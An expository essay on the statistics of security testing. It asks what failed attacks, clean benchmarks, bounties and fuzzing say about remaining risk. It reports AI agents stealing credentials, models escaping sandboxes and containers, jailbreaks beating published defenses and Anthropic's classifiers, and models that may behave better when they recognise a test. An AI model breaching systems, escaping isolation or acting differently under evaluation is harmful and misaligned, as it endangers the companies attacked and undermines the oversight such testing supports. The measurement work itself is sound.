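A real attack in November 2026 shows how closely the steps of a campaign can depend on one another. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent two weeks trying to steal credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company. The agent sent about 70,000 requests in three bursts, and none succeeded. Perplexity later found the attacker's files on an exposed server, in which the agent had marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends. Later tasks had returned to 19 of these as starting points for something new. The bursts would support 4.4 nines per request if they were 70,000 independent tests, but they support only 0.02 nines as one campaign.

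A campaign of 70,000 requests and a campaign of ten each count as one campaign. q₁ accounts for the difference in effort, because a longer campaign breaks more weak systems. If the hazard were constant, doubling the length of a campaign would be worth exactly as much as running a second one. But if attackers try their best ideas first and then run out, a fresh team is worth more than another month from the old one.

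### Tests that share a template

Benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem. Their writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, then n prompts are worth roughly

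n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With 25 prompts to a template and a correlation of only 0.1, a benchmark of 520 prompts shrinks to about 153, and the 95% upper limit after a clean run rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate, and prefers a model of the correlation itself when much depends on the answer.

If all the tests belong to one group, the formula gives at most 1/ρ independent tests, however many are run. A million requests with a correlation of 0.01 then count as at most a hundred independent tests, which is a compromise between counting every request and counting the whole campaign as one test.

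Kaur finds a real example in the documentation for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic ran 328 harmful prompts and flagged four on which the model did worse than a plain refusal, which puts the failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and reported the number of flagged prompts rather than flagged responses. On one flagged prompt, about half of the responses went wrong. The failure rate per response is what matters to users, since they receive responses, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

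### Measuring a red team

To measure q₁, testers need to run the same attacks on a positive control, a system they know is weak. The other compilers served this purpose in the Csmith tests of CompCert. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests identify these models as weak.

A handful of controls gives only a rough estimate. If a red team breaks nine out of ten systems with planted flaws, the best guess for q₁ is 0.9, but at 95% confidence it could be as low as 0.61. If q₁ were 0.61 and q₀ were 0.1, one failed campaign would lower the chance of weakness from 50% to 30%, rather than to the 10% implied by q₁ = 0.9. Measuring q₀ is even harder, because it requires systems known to be acceptable. However, its exact value matters little if it is small, and an upper limit is enough for a cautious calculation because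 a higher q₀ makes the evidence weaker.

A control also has to resemble the target. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and a team that knows a flaw is there will keep looking longer, so testers shouldn't know which targets are controls. An AI model may also recognize a test and behave better than usual. If the reference model used to measure q₁ doesn't do this, the measured q₁ will be too high, and a clean result will be worth less than the formula suggests.

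The agent that failed at Perplexity broke into two other companies. According to Help Net Security, it found a working credential in one customer's deleted files, and at the other company it logged into an exposed demonstration system and collected passwords over 15 hours. Because the agent could breach a real business, its failure at Perplexity is better evidence of Perplexity's security than the same 70,000 requests from an unknown source would be.

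This still doesn't give a value for q₁. The exposed server was probably one part of a larger operation, so nobody outside that operation knows how many companies the agent attacked without success. Both successes also started from something left in the open, so they provide little evidence about whether the agent could find a subtle flaw. And if success means getting the access to Amazon's AI models that the attacker wanted, the agent had failed at all three companies.

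### When a clean benchmark outweighs a failure

Kaur shows that enough failed attacks can sometimes be at least as informative as one successful attack, though security specialists tend to think otherwise. The table gives the result of a 520-prompt benchmark for three kinds of failure, from common to rare. In each row, an acceptable model fails half as often as a weak one, and the tester initially considers the model equally likely to be either.

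| Failure rate of a weak model | Chance that the model is weak, after no failures | Chance that the model is weak, after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.2% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

In the middle row, a clean run moves the tester's estimate by 13 points and a failure moves it by only 4, so the clean run is stronger evidence. In the bottom row, failures are so rare that even a weak model would probably pass, so a clean run provides almost no evidence. Kaur puts the crossing point for 520 prompts at a failure rate of 0.13%, and this rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of prompts.

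Kaur emphasizes the top row, where the clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the failure. But in that row a single failure also counts in the model's favor, because a weak model should have failed about five times in 520 prompts. A clean run outweighs a failure that counts against the model only at failure rates between 0.13% and 0.27%, a fairly narrow band.

The comparison also concerns how often a model fails, but a security owner sometimes needs to know whether a harmful output is possible at all. One reproducible example proves that it is, while a run with no failures leaves the question almost entirely open. An attacker who can reuse a successful input cares mainly about whether one exists.

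Testing for rare failures with larger benchmarks eventually becomes impractical. With 100,000 independent prompts, a run without failures can't halve the odds that a model is weak if a weak model fails less than about once in 72,000 prompts. Kaur argues that developers should then say that clean tests can't certify the model, and state what other evidence they rely on. This limit applies to fixed prompts, and a skilled attack campaign can provide stronger evidence because it fails far more often against an acceptable system than against a weak one.

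### What a null result has to report

Most of what a reader needs in order to weigh a failed attack is already in the tester's hands. Kaur's reporting template has more than twenty entries, of which these matter most:

- the threat model, and the kind of breach the test looked for
- what counted as one trial, and how many independent trials there were
- the exact number of breaches, counted in the same unit as the trials
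- how strongly results within a group were correlated
- q₁, with the positive control used to measure it, and at least an upper limit on q₀
- the likelihood ratio, and the threshold it had to reach

The threshold should be fixed before the test so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of failures and tests. None of the documents gave the correlations.

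Testers should also say how many results they couldn't judge. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) warn against recording such results as failed attacks in *Agentic Security*, a study of automated penetration testing. The responses that an automated judge can't score tend to be the most evasive and severe, so counting them as failed attacks hides the worst cases. If a tester reports 299 clean tests but one of them was an unscored breach, the claim of two nines fails, because supporting it with one breach takes 473 tests. Adding a second judge helps only if the two make different mistakes.

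### 108 attempts to escape a sandbox

A 2026 trial by Perplexity and the chip maker NVIDIA shows how much these details can change a result. They tested SPACE, a sandbox for AI agents that Perplexity had launched in July (Dotson, 2026, *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful*). SPACE runs each agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to keep the agent away from the real one. Nine AI models made 108 attempts in total, and none escaped from the virtual machine.

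If the 108 attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an escape would be 2.7% per attempt, or 1.6 nines. But attempts by the same model probably resemble one another, since a model that can't identify a suitable flaw on its first attempt is unlikely to identify one on its twelfth. The table applies the design effect assuming 12 attempts per model.

| Correlation between attempts by the same model | Effective number of attempts | Approximate 95% upper limit | Nines |
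|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108 | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 5.7% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 16% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 9 | 28% | 0.5 |

Even nine may be too many, because developers train their models on similar material and the models may share gaps in knowledge. None of these limits covers a more capable model released later. On AISI's simulated company network, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were a very poor guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra could do.

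The models did find loopholes in SPACE's network restrictions. This contradicted *Perplexity unveils SPACE, a secure sandbox platform for AI agents*, which had said at the launch that a compromised agent could not reach anything outside its permitted scope. "No escapes in 108 attempts" is accurate for the virtual machine, but if the security requirements include control of the network, the trial did find breaches. For many owners, the network matters most. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did their damage over the internet.

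The loopholes make the virtual machine's record slightly more persuasive, because they show that at least some of the models were looking for flaws and could recognize one. But they are a poor positive control, because getting around a network rule and breaking out of a virtual machine take different skills. A better control would give the same nine models the same time and tools to attack a virtual machine with a known flaw.

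Existing benchmarks offer part of such a control. *SandboxEscapeBench*, introduced in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), has 18 scenarios in which a model tries to break out of a container. Containers are a lighter kind of isolation that usually shares the core of the host's operating system. Leading models reliably escaped when the container had common configuration mistakes, and had some success with harder flaws. AISI, which released the benchmark, found that no model solved the hardest scenarios and that models succeeded more often with more computing power. So failure to escape from a badly configured container would be informative, while failure against a hard target might only mean that the testers stopped too soon.

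Current models can escape from virtual machines too. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) explains that a useful virtual machine has to share some software and communication channels with its host, which an agent can attack. The security firm reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from a different virtual machine three times, twice after updates.

Engineers later repaired SPACE's network loopholes, so the 108 attempts aren't evidence about the repaired rules unless somebody repeated the tests. They are still evidence about the virtual machine if the repairs didn't change it. In October, Perplexity also began giving SPACE away as open-source software (Albergotti, 2026, *Perplexity to give away its AI security software*). Outsiders can now look for flaws and report them, but attackers can read the code too. If the models in the trial couldn't read it, the 2.7% figure doesn't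 apply to attackers who can.

### When designers attack their own defenses

Designers usually test a defense before they publish it, and machine learning research has documented unusually well how published defenses fare against later attacks. Much of this evidence concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that cause a model to make a mistake. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on an effect that made standard attacks fail without making the model robust. The researchers designed attacks to suit each of these seven, and broke six completely and one partially.

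The obvious lesson was that designers should use adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built for the particular defense, and many began to. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen newer defenses that had withstood their designers' own adaptive attacks, and broke all of them.

Defenses for language models have fared no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of the original papers gave attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. An increase in the success rate from 1% to more than 90%, for example, takes a defense from 2 nines to less than 0.05. The paper also used results from a contest with more than 500 human participants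 and $20,000 in prizes, in which people got past every defense they faced.

These studies can't serve as a positive control for designers' own tests, because designers who break their own defense usually fix it or drop it, and readers see only the defenses that passed. All thirteen defenses in the 2020 study were weak, and the designers' tests missed all thirteen. If these were a random sample of weak defenses, that would put q₁ for such tests below 21% at 95% confidence. With only the passing defenses published, however, a test that caught 80% of weak defenses would leave the same record as a test that caught none.

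The studies show that a published defense that has survived only its designer's tests is often weak. This can happen even when the tests are fairly good, if most proposed defenses are weak. Suppose 95% of proposed defenses are weak, and the designer's test catches 80% of those while passing every sound one. Of the defenses that pass, 79% will still be weak. However, researchers tend to pick defenses they expect to break, so the true share of weak defenses may be lower than these studies suggest.

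The attackers in these studies knew exactly how each defense worked and had plenty of computing power, so a defense that falls to them may still stop a casual attacker. A designer can fairly make that weaker claim if the threat model is limited to casual attackers, but not after promising near-zero success against all attackers. For the payment company, its own engineers' failure to break in therefore deserves much less weight than a failure by outsiders who wanted to succeed and had been told how the system works.

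### Three trials of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have undergone more demanding testing. These filters check users' requests and the model's answers, and Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first trial, in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over about two months looking for a universal jailbreak. To count as universal in this trial, a jailbreak had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody won the top prize of $15,000.

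The participants spent those 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run, although people sometimes cite the hours as evidence for the filters that Anthropic uses. Anthropic then built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, when 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Four participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. In 2026 it introduced a cheaper successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. After 1,700 hours of attacks, testers had found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

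The last column of the table gives the lowest average effort per universal jailbreak that is consistent with each result at 95% confidence, assuming a constant hazard.

| System tested | Hours of attack | Universal jailbreaks | Lowest plausible average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 3,000 | 0 | 1,000 hours |
| Public challenge version | 3,700 | 1 | 780 hours |
| 2026 successor | 1,700 | 0 | 570 hours |

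These figures alone are not enough to tell which system is strongest. If the first two were equally hard to break, the single success had a 55% chance of occurring in the public challenge because that trial had more hours. A system as strong as the public version, at one jailbreak per 3,700 hours, would have a 63% chance of surviving the successor's 1,700 hours. Anthropic may have good technical reasons to think that the successor is better, but the absence of a universal jailbreak is only weak additional evidence.

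Hours are also a doubtful unit here, since participants worked separately and may have started with the same ideas. If each participant counts as one campaign, the upper limit on the chance that a participant finds a universal jailbreak is 1.6% for the prototype and 1.4% for the public version. The public version's trial supports a slightly stronger claim per participant, despite including a success, because it had nearly twice as many people.

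That claim is about one participant, but a public service faces many. If each person has a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a thousand of them have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the finder can share it with everyone else. An hour of an average participant's work is also not equivalent to an hour of work by one of AISI's specialists.

### What an unclaimed bounty shows

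Anthropic could report the number of participants and hours because it tracked them. Many companies instead run an open bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a vulnerability, and then point out that nobody has claimed the top reward.

The size of the reward limits what a failed attack campaign can show. Someone whose time is worth $150 an hour, and who sees a 10% chance of winning $15,000, has reason to spend about ten hours searching. An unclaimed reward is then some evidence against flaws that a good searcher would find in ten hours, but very little evidence against those that take 200. Some people will search for longer, for fun or reputation, but an owner who relies on them should have some idea of how many there are.

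The number of searchers matters just as much, but the bounty's web page doesn't show it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious flaw exists. If it does, each capable searcher independently has a 2% chance of finding it, and 80% of finders would report it. If 50 people search and the reward goes unclaimed, the chance that the flaw exists falls to 31%. If only five people search, it falls to 48%.

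Finders who don't report are a bigger problem when the flaw is worth more to them than the reward. If a vulnerability would let a thief take $1 million from the payment company, a $15,000 reward won't persuade the thief to report it. Honest searchers may still claim the reward, but it then measures only how hard the system is for honest people to break, and the company's losses depend on how hard it is for thieves.

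Owners can learn more by raising the reward in steps and publishing how many people took part. If a $5,000 reward brings in several reports and, after repairs, a $50,000 reward brings in none, the owner has some evidence that the repairs raised the cost of an attack. The owner can also plant a few flaws of known difficulty as positive controls, to show whether anybody competent is looking.

Even a large reward can fail to expose a weakness if too few people understand the problem. Two prizes were offered for breaking small versions of SIKE. Udovenko and Vitto broke the easier version, which had a $5,000 prize, in 2021. The harder version had a $50,000 prize but remained unbroken until 2022, when Castryck and Decru found an attack that also broke the full-sized versions.

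## What weaknesses already found say about the rest

Most attack tests find flaws. After repairing them, the owner wants to know the residual risk, which is the probability of failure from flaws that testing hasn't found yet. The zero-failure bound doesn't apply, because there were failures. But the findings provide evidence that a test that finds nothing can't, such as how quickly new flaws turned up and how often two testers found the same one.

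### Why each repair buys less

Engineers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again. A reliability growth model uses the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to test data from a command-and-control system.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure | Test time divided by mean time to failure |
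|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, total test time rose by a factor of 12, but the mean time to failure rose by a factor of less than 4, a gain of about 0.6 nines. If that trend continued, gaining another full nine would take about 80 times as much testing. The ten repairs after the 40th failure cut the failure rate nearly five times as much as the last ten did, in about a fifth of the test time.

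Littlewood and Strigini explain this by the fact that some faults cause failures more often than others. Engineers will probably find and remove a fault that causes a failure every hour before one that causes a failure every year. The faults that remain take longer to find, and removing one makes less difference. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

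In security, a fault's size depends on who is looking for it, as with the one-in-a-billion transaction number. Skilled people still tend to find large faults first, but "large" then means easy for them to find. The growth curve therefore predicts how hard the next flaw will be to find by the same methods. It also assumes that repairs work.

### Findings seen only once

A simple estimate of residual risk is the share of tests that produced a finding no other test produced. Whichever test came last, it would have revealed something new only if it was one of these. The share is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal something new.

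The algebra confirms this. Suppose that each test has one result, that tests are independent, and that result j has probability pⱼ. After n tests, the chance that the next one gives a result not yet seen is

Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ

The expected number of results seen exactly once in n tests is

Σ n × pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing the second expression by n gives the first, with n − 1 in place of n. If f₁ is the number of results seen exactly once, the chance of something new on the next test is therefore about

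f₁ / n

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine. Turing's colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953 as a way to estimate how many animals belong to unrecorded species.

Suppose the payment company runs 200 independent tests. Nothing goes wrong in 150 of them, one flaw appears 30 times, another appears 16 times, and four more appear once each. The chance that the next test reveals a new flaw is about 4/200, or 2%. If engineers repair all six flaws without adding any, the system has about 1.7 nines per test. If the company started counting tests again from zero, it would need 149 clean ones to show the same figure at 95% confidence.

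The two figures aren't equivalent, because Good-Turing gives a best guess rather than an upper limit. With only four flaws found exactly once, the true chance could easily be twice the estimate. The estimate would be zero if every flaw had appeared at least twice, or if the tests had found no flaws at all, but the true chance could still be above zero.

### Residual risk in fuzzing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) studies fuzzing, which is automated testing with generated inputs. It counts the paths that inputs take through the program's code. These are more common than flaws, so the method avoids an estimate of zero. A flaw that testing hasn't found must lie on a path that no input has taken yet, so the chance that the next input takes a new path is at least as high as the chance that it triggers a new flaw.

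Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on a program that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the program had not crashed, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or 5.2 nines per input. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had risen to 6.1 nines.

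If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a stricter limit on crashes from the same 12 hours, at 7.3 nines. So Good-Turing is more useful for deciding whether to keep fuzzing than for certifying a run without crashes. After 12 hours the fuzzer was finding a new path about every minute and a half, and after 24 hours about every 15 minutes.

A related formula, Chao1, also uses f₂, the number of paths seen exactly twice, and estimates the number still unseen as about f₁² / (2f₂). At 12 hours this gave 447² / 140, or roughly 1,430 unseen paths, and at 24 hours it gave about 110. Böhme kept the fuzzer running for a week, and it found about 450 more paths after the 12-hour mark and about 300 after the 24-hour mark. The first estimate was therefore probably much too high, and the second was certainly too low.

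The Good-Turing estimate can also be misleading when one test produces many findings at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program in which the hundredth input is the first to enter a large unexplored region and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate, f₁/n, rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the tests that produced at least one finding no other test did. There are three in this example, so the estimate becomes 3%.

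The same correction makes the method usable for attack campaigns, which often find several flaws each. Suppose the payment company hires 20 teams to attack the same version without sharing notes. Seven of the teams report flaws that no other team found, twelve in total. The company should expect 12/20, or 0.6, new flaws from a twenty-first team, and the chance that this team finds anything new is 7/20, or 35%. Even if the company perfectly repaired every flaw already found, the system would have only about half a nine per campaign. If just one team had reported anything unique, the estimated chance would be 5%, which is 1.3 nines. Even with results that good, a claim of three nines would need around a thousand campaigns.

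When Lee and Böhme tested their method on four programs with real bugs, it overestimated the chance of finding a new bug by factors of roughly 40 to 350. Ordinary Good-Turing was worse, with factors of about 120 to 3,600. Both err on the safe side here because most new paths contain no bug, but an owner who relied on them could understate a program's reliability by two or three nines.

### When the tester learns

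Those results come from fuzzers that generate every input in the same way. Many fuzzers, including AFL, adapt by keeping any input that reaches new code and creating variations on it, so each discovery makes certain others more likely. Good-Turing weights all tests equally, including those run before the fuzzer had any discoveries to build on, so it can underestimate the chance that the next test will find something new.

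Böhme's 2018 study found that the estimates performed reasonably well despite this adaptation. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer adapts. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that level of risk.

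The existing corrections are very imprecise. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators meant for adaptive fuzzing on eight programs. One was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by 3.4 nines on average. The other two were too high by an average of 1.9 and 1.5 nines. Switching estimators could therefore change the result for the same run by five nines. Human attackers also adapt, and nobody has a comparable correction for them.

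Böhme's figures are also limited to inputs that the fuzzer could have generated from its starting files. For security, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) correspondingly limits the estimate to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer, which is a fairly narrow threat model.

### Two teams on one system

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Testers can do the same with flaws. Suppose one team finds a flaws, another finds b, and m flaws are on both lists. If the teams work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, the second team should find the same share of the first team's flaws as of all flaws. So m/a is about b/N, where N is the total, and

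N ≈ a × b / m

If two teams find 20 and 15 flaws with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. They have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If they had only three in common, the estimate would be 100, with 68 remaining. Little overlap suggests that each team has found only a small share of the flaws.

Both assumptions usually fail in a way that makes the estimate too low. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and both teams use tools that can detect only the same 30. Each team finds 20 of those 30, and by chance about 13 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 31, which would leave four to find, but 73 actually remain. The overlap was high because the teams shared tools, and the 70 flaws those tools could not detect had no effect on the calculation. Even without shared tools, both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, which also increases the overlap. Teams that deliberately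 divide the work between them hardly overlap at all, which makes the estimate too high.

Using different AI models may not be enough to make two teams independent. The newsletter *Examine Your Assumptions* reports that the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two severe flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites. Researchers at Wiz found the same two days later with Gemini 4 Argon, though the flaws had been in the code for more than ten years. If neither team found anything else, the formula gives a total of two flaws and none remaining. But it is more likely that the teams found the same flaws because models able to find flaws of this kind had become available to both at about the same time.

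### Do vulnerabilities run out?

If a program contains a limited stock of vulnerabilities, finding and repairing them should eventually make new discoveries less frequent. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for this decline in four operating systems and couldn't rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. Reports showed no convincing decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. They did decline for Red Hat 6.2, but other factors could explain that. If repairs hardly shrink the stock, disclosing vulnerabilities may help attackers more than it helps users.

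Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), reply that Rescorla's database didn't reliably record when each vulnerability entered the code. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, and used its complete history of changes to date each flaw. They then tracked the vulnerabilities already present in the May 1998 version over the next seven and a half years.

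People reported 58 of these old vulnerabilities in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The 95% intervals for the two counts, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven reliability growth models, and one fitted the data and predicted acceptably. Based on that model, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

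This is good evidence of a decline, but the decline was slow. According to the model, the rate of reports fell from one every 20 days to one every 42 days, a gain of 0.3 nines in seven and a half years. Half of the reported old vulnerabilities had taken at least 2.6 years to be found. At the final rate, people would still report about nine vulnerabilities a year in the old code alone.

The decline also doesn't necessarily mean that fewer flaws remain. Ozment and Schechter point out that the rate of discovery depends on how many people search, for how long and with what skill, and vulnerability reports don't record these things. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. A drop in fixes might therefore mean that there are fewer flaws or that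 fewer people are working on them.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They conclude that both became less vulnerable with time, although newer code wasn't necessarily more secure than older code. Their data end in 2020, and Firefox's record since then makes the optimistic reading harder to accept.

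### Firefox meets a stronger searcher

Mozilla fixed 258 vulnerabilities in Firefox in all of 2025 and 423 in April 2026 alone, according to Security.NL's *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken*. The number rose because AI helped Mozilla find more of the existing flaws, not because the code had suddenly become worse. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a search with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

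A growth curve fitted to the 2025 figures, at about 21 fixes a month, would have been wrong about April by a factor of 20. The curve could have accurately described what fuzzers and human researchers were likely to find, but it contained no information about flaws that those methods rarely reached.

It is less clear how serious the 271 flaws were. Buntz (2026), in *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity*, reports that only three received their own CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, and describes the rest as less severe. But Mozilla used to group memory-safety flaws it found internally under a single CVE, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. The small number of CVEs is therefore weak evidence that the flaws were minor.

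Mozilla is hopeful that the stock of undiscovered vulnerabilities in Firefox will run out. Jacobs, in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, quotes Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox, as saying that automated tools could now cover, "as far as we can tell, the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs". If that is right, the number of new findings should eventually drop sharply and stay low even as models improve.

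It hadn't dropped that far by late October, when Firefox 159 fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them rated high, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). The fall from 271 to 167 doesn't establish a trend, because Mozilla had meanwhile begun to publish a separate advisory for each flaw and to release new versions more often, and the October figure includes flaws from every source.

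Work on the Linux kernel suggests that better search methods are still finding more vulnerabilities there. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes a team at Arizona State University that found about 300 vulnerabilities with older GPT models. Improving the models' workflow raised the total to about 600, and training them on the properties of known vulnerabilities raised it to about 1,000. A capture-recapture estimate based on two runs of the first method could easily have missed most of these vulnerabilities.

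Industry-wide vulnerability counts are even harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that some of the 2026 increase comes from organizations adding old records, and that dips often occur because analysts are on vacation. The share of new vulnerabilities that need urgent attention has stayed small and steady.

To test more fairly whether the weaknesses are running out, Mozilla could run one model, with the same budget and instructions, on each successive release, and measure separately how much it finds in old code. It could also run that model 20 times on a single version and count the runs that found a weakness no other run did. If those numbers fell towards zero, Mozilla would have good evidence that attackers with the same model would find little. Mozilla would still have to repeat the tests for a stronger model.

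### Forecasting from near misses

Testers can also learn from attacks that nearly succeed. An AI model's answers vary at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. A tester who asks only once will almost certainly see a refusal, but measuring the probability of compliance will show how close the request came to working.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such near misses to predict failures at a larger scale. It defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that the query produces the unwanted behavior. Most queries have a tiny p, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest p, so the task is to predict the highest p in a much larger set of queries.

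Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a pattern for this upper tail. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If the tail has the expected shape, called a Gumbel tail, then the score that only one query in n exceeds satisfies

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

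Under the formula, the worst query's nines shrink by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in a million chance of working, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The nines have fallen by a third, from six to four, and the forecast is that they will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Nines against the worst query | Chance that the worst query works |
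|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | 1.7% |

A benchmark that ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would very probably record no failures, so its results would not show that someone with 100,000 queries could find one that works about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and used it to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. Across their experiments, the larger set was up to about a thousand times the size of the smaller one. For most of this work they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute without sampling thousands of responses.

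The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability 72% of the time, and 86% when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 nines. If that average covers the same set of forecasts, 72% of which were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 nines on average. A fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test.

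The method was more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Its average error there was 0.17 nines, and it correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query would work more than half the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also applies extreme-value theory to unseen queries, and estimates the chance that at least one of n queries will exceed a chosen level of risk.

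All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues generated their test queries by giving another model a fixed instruction, and the simulated attackers didn't learn from refusals. The method therefore forecasts what would happen if people sent a thousand times as many queries of the same kind.

A new kind of attack comes from a different source, so its success rate needn't lie on the fitted line. An engineer can use a century of river levels to estimate the worst flood in the next thousand years, but the estimate doesn't cover a dam bursting upstream, however well the curve fits. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring elicitation probabilities while a model is in use and updating the forecast as queries change. This would help once examples of a new attack arrived, but the first could succeed before the forecast changed.

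## When layers of defence add nines

No affordable test can show six nines for a single defense, so owners often try to get there by stacking several. Suppose the payment company puts three layers between attackers and its money: a filter on incoming requests, a fraud detector and a staff check on large payments. Each layer stops 99% of attacks. The chance that an attack gets past all three would then seem to be

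0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

which is six nines. This argument also makes testing look cheap. Showing two nines for one layer takes 299 clean tests, so about 900 tests cover all three layers, whereas showing six nines for the whole system takes about three million.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently. An attack that has beaten the filter must be no more likely than any other to beat the fraud detector. That is doubtful if most of the attacks that beat the filter come from skilled attackers.

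### The covariance term

Let P(x) be the probability that the next attack is x, and let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that layers A and B miss it. Layer A's overall miss rate, Q_A, is the average of θ_A(x) over all attacks, and Q_B is the same average for layer B. Even if the two layers' misses are independent for any particular attack, the chance that both miss the next one is

Σ P(x) × θ_A(x) × θ_B(x)

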